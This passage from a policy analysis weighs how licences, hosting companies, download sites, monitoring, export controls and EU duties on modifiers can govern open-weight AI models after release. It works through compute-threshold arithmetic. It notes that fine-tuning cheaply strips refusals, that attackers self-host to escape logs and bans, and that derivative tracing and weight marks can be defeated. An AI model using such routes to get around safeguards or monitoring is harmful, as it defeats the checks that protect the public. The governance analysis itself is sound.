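| Licence | Strong, because the developer can sue | Weak, because a lawsuit is rarely worth it | None in practice |
| Download site | Weak once the company has the file | Moderate, because the site can remove the page | None |
| Monitoring | Strong if the company watches its own users | Limited to what people post publicly | None until someone detects an attack |
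| Export controls | Moderate, because the company can refuse customers | Weak | Weak, except as a limit on buying new chips |
| EU duties on modifiers | Strong if the company changes the model significantly | Weak, because most changes are small | None if regulators cannot find the group |

#### Licences

GLM-5.3's licence is an example of a control that reaches only large, visible companies. It lets almost anyone use, change, share and sell the model. But a company that sells AI models as a service must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates together have had more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

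This clause might improve safety at the big cloud companies, which serve many customers and could lose a lot in court. It does not affect smaller hosting companies, which may have weaker checks. It also does not apply to GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version that Z.ai published under the MIT licence, which allows any use.

Licence terms also get lost as people modify a model. Tse and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, for the finding that the original model's restrictions do not reliably carry over to derivatives that people upload again. Someone might fine-tune a restricted model and post it without the original terms, and the next person to build on it would not know the restrictions existed.

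To illustrate how quickly this could happen, suppose that 80% of people who post a derivative include the restrictions correctly, and that nobody restores them once they are missing. After three generations of derivatives, about 51% (0.8³) would still carry the restrictions, and after five, about 33% would. The original terms might still be legally binding, but even honest users would have trouble following them if they had never seen them.

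DeepSeek plans to cover its four risk areas in its licences and acceptable-use terms. But it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, so it would have to add separate terms or change the licence to bind people who download them to those restrictions.

#### Hosting companies and download sites

Tse and colleagues regard the platforms that distribute models and the companies that run them for others as the main remaining points of control. They suggest that these businesses take over some of the identity checks and monitoring that the developer can no longer do.

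This could work quite well for the largest models, because few people can run them at home. The full version of GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes, so most users will rely on a hosting company. But compressed copies range from 217 to 801 gigabytes. KIberblick calculates that an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, costing a little over €10,000, could just about load a 467-gigabyte version. A criminal group that expects to make money could easily afford that, though most hobbyists could not.

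KIberblick argues that the release helps attackers less than it seems, because someone who can afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. This is true of the model's raw ability, but an attacker would buy the hardware to avoid the provider's refusals, logs and account bans. KIberblick accepts that nobody can block a self-hosted model.

Download sites can make dangerous derivatives harder to find. Researchers have developed ways to trace a derivative to its original model, and to put hidden marks in the weights that survive some modifications. A site could use these methods to recognise a version of GLM-5.3 that someone had stripped of its refusals and uploaded under another name. Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat both methods with some effort.

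A stricter approach would be to encrypt the weights so that they run only on chips with an authorised key. Someone could then refuse a user even after the download. This would also remove much of the independence that people want from open weights, and nobody has yet demonstrated the approach on a frontier model.

#### Monitoring

After a release, DeepSeek will follow news and research about its models and take reports of problems through a published contact address. These channels could alert it to a popular jailbreak or a dangerous derivative on a public site, but they are much less likely to reveal what someone is doing on a private computer.

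Tse and colleagues note that the same limitation applies to open-weight models generally, citing a March 2026 report on monitoring by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4). Victims and security researchers may therefore notice misuse before the developer does. In August 2026, for example, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Such findings can help other defenders and inform the decision about the next model.

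#### Export controls

Export controls can be powerful while a company still holds the weights. In June 2026, a US export control order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order worked, though crudely, because Anthropic controlled all access to the models.

With published weights, there is no such company. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. A government could require a licence before a developer in its territory publishes the weights, which would add an official gate before release. It could also restrict which customers a cloud company serves, or limit sales of the chips that large models need.

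Each of these has a gap. The US cannot require a Chinese developer to get a licence before releasing a model, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Chip controls limit training more than use, since a compressed GLM-5.3 fits on a desktop computer and the full model can run on Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei.

### European duties on people who modify models

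Under European Union rules, a company that significantly changes a model becomes the provider of the modified version, which can create a new gate after release. If the modified model poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause harm on a very large scale, the company must evaluate it, run adversarial tests on it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. This applies even if the company started from a free download.

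The rule fills a gap in the single-gate model, because the original developer cannot test every derivative, while the company that makes a significant one can test it and knows more about the changes. How much of the gap it fills depends on what counts as significant. Tse and colleagues count a modification as significant if it substantially changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. These are the right criteria, but they are hard to measure, so regulators have good reason to want a simpler one based on the amount of computation.

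Suppose a modifier became a provider only after using more than one third of the computation that trained the original model. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, the line would be

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A common estimate of the computation needed for training is six operations for each weight and each token. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens would then take

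6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is less than two millionths of the amount needed to cross the threshold. The modifier would have to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach it.

Fine-tuning on this scale can still remove a model's refusals or add to its abilities. The s1 experiment took about seven hours on one chip with a top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. It therefore used at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, so a compute threshold a thousand times lower would not have covered it either.

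A much richer attacker could also stay below the computing threshold for becoming a provider under this rule. When OpenAI tested what others might do with gpt-oss, it assumed a computing budget of at least $1 million. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, or at most about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just over half the threshold.

Computation is a poor way to identify which modified models deserve a regulator's attention, because removing a model's refusals can take less of it than teaching the model to write in a company's style. A high compute threshold still has some merit, since thousands of harmless derivatives appear for each one that deserves attention. It would spare a law firm that trains a model on its own contracts, or a volunteer who compresses a model to fit on a smaller computer, from duties designed for large AI companies.

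A better rule would use computation as one trigger and add others based on what the modifier did. For example, it could require a company to test its derivative if the company removed safeguards, trained the model on hacking tasks, or advertised a large gain in a dangerous skill. Regulators could enforce this against a company with an office and customers in Europe. When deciding whether to publish its model, the original developer would still have to assume that some people who modify it will never report to anyone.
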